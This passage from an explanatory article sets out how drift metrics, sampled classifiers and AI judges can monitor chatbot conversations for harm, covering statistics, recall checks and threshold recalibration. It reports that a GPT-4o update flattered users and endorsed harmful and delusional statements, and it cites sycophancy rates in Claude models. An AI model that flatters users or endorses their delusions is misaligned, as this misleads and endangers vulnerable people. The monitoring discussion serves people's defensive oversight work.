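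The service can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the new model to a random group of users while the others keep the old one. Both groups then use the service during the same news events and on the same days of the week. With 100,000 independent conversations in each group, a difference of 0.3 points is about three standard errors.

The metric can show that conversations have changed, but it won't detect an increase in rare harm. If the share of harmful conversations doubled from 0.07% to 0.14%, and the metric flagged 18% of them, the overall flag rate would rise by only 0.009 percentage points, about a seventh of a standard error. Harm alone would raise the rate by 0.3 points only if more than two in every hundred conversations turned from harmless to harmful. A rise that large is therefore more likely to mean that the model's style has changed for many users.

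Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it four days later because it flattered users and endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

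A daily chart of sentiment in ChatGPT's replies might have shown the flattery within a day or two. Nobody appears to have tested this on the conversations from that week, and the rise in positive sentiment might have been small if the earlier version was already effusive.

When the company knows what to look for, a classifier applied to a random sample gives a more meaningful answer than a drift metric. Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000 and removed most of the dependence between conversations. It then used a classifier to find those in which people sought personal guidance. In the same work, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving guidance on relationships.

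Sampling is also affordable, since judging 10,000 conversations of 100 turns each costs about $38 at the GPT-4o-mini rate above. In a sample that size, a rise in the share with excessive flattery from 10% to 12% would be more than six standard errors. The drift metric is most useful here for changes that nobody has written a classifier for, since it can cover every conversation and the service needs to keep only the daily totals. If the totals jumped, staff could sample some conversations to find out why.

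### Finding transcripts for research

Researchers who want to understand long conversations can tolerate a detector with low precision. At the 0.07% rate of harm used above, reading 1,000 random transcripts would turn up 0.7 harmful ones on average. Choosing the 1,000 from the top 5% of drift scores would turn up 2.6, and choosing them from the top 0.1% would turn up 6.6. The researchers would still read mostly harmless transcripts, but no one would be interrupted or warned. Reading people's conversations still raises privacy concerns.

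A metric could also help within a single transcript. Fortune reports that Steven Adler studied all of Allan Brooks's million-word exchange with ChatGPT, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A graph of sentiment or anchor distance could help a reviewer choose which days to read first. The graph could miss an important turn that used ordinary words, so it should guide only the order of reading, and the reviewer should still have the whole transcript.

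A collection of transcripts chosen by drift will exaggerate how much harmful conversations drift, because harmful conversations that stay on one subject are less likely to be included. A researcher who used the collection to test a drift metric would overestimate its recall. Adding a random sample and recording how each transcript was chosen prevents this mistake.

Large companies can use AI judges, which are more capable than drift metrics. OpenAI describes judges that review millions of conversations, explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. Some of the problems they found showed only in subtle shifts of tone, and some appeared to be imperceptible to users. Drift scores could still help check these judges, because conversations with unusual drift that a judge labels harmless are a reasonable place to look for problems it missed. A researcher outside the company could also use drift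 scores to rank exported logs without paying for a judge.

### How to test a metric before using it

Before a service acts on a drift metric, it should record the metric's scores on live traffic while still relying only on its existing safeguards. Staff should choose which harmful event to predict, the minimum useful warning time and the alarm threshold before they see the results. Otherwise, they can make almost any metric look good by changing what counts as an early alarm.

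They should then compare harmful conversations with harmless ones with the same number of turns and a similar number of words. For example, if a user first shows signs of a delusion at turn 60 and a useful warning has to come ten turns earlier, they should compare the first 50 turns of that conversation with the first 50 turns of harmless ones on similar topics.

A second comparison should use ordinary traffic and test the metric against a detector that uses only the number of turns so far. The metric should stay only if adding it to the turn count catches more harm at the same false-positive rate.

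Checking flagged conversations measures precision but not recall, so people also have to read a random sample of unflagged ones. This takes a lot of reading because few unflagged conversations are harmful. In the earlier example, with a 5% false-positive rate and 18% recall, about 0.06% of them are. A reviewer who read 1,000 would have a 55% chance of finding no harmful ones. After such a result, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 missed cases per million conversations.

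Finding ten missed cases would require reading about 16,600 unflagged conversations, which would take nearly 1,400 hours at five minutes each. The service could reduce this work by using an LLM judge to screen a much larger random sample and having people check the conversations it marks as harmful, along with some of those it doesn't. The service could also sample more heavily from long or emotional conversations, as long as it gives them correspondingly less weight when calculating recall.

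Companies need to recalibrate the threshold after every change to the model or its instructions. If a new model shifts the scores of harmless conversations towards the threshold by 0.3 standard deviations, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 8.9%. Companies sometimes change the instructions for safety reasons. When Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the instructions for Claude.ai.

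Recalibration would defeat population monitoring, however. If the service adjusts the threshold after each update to flag 5% of conversations, the flag rate stays at 5% whether or not the update changed anything. A service that wants both uses needs two thresholds, one it recalibrates for alarms on individual conversations and one it keeps fixed to compare models over time.
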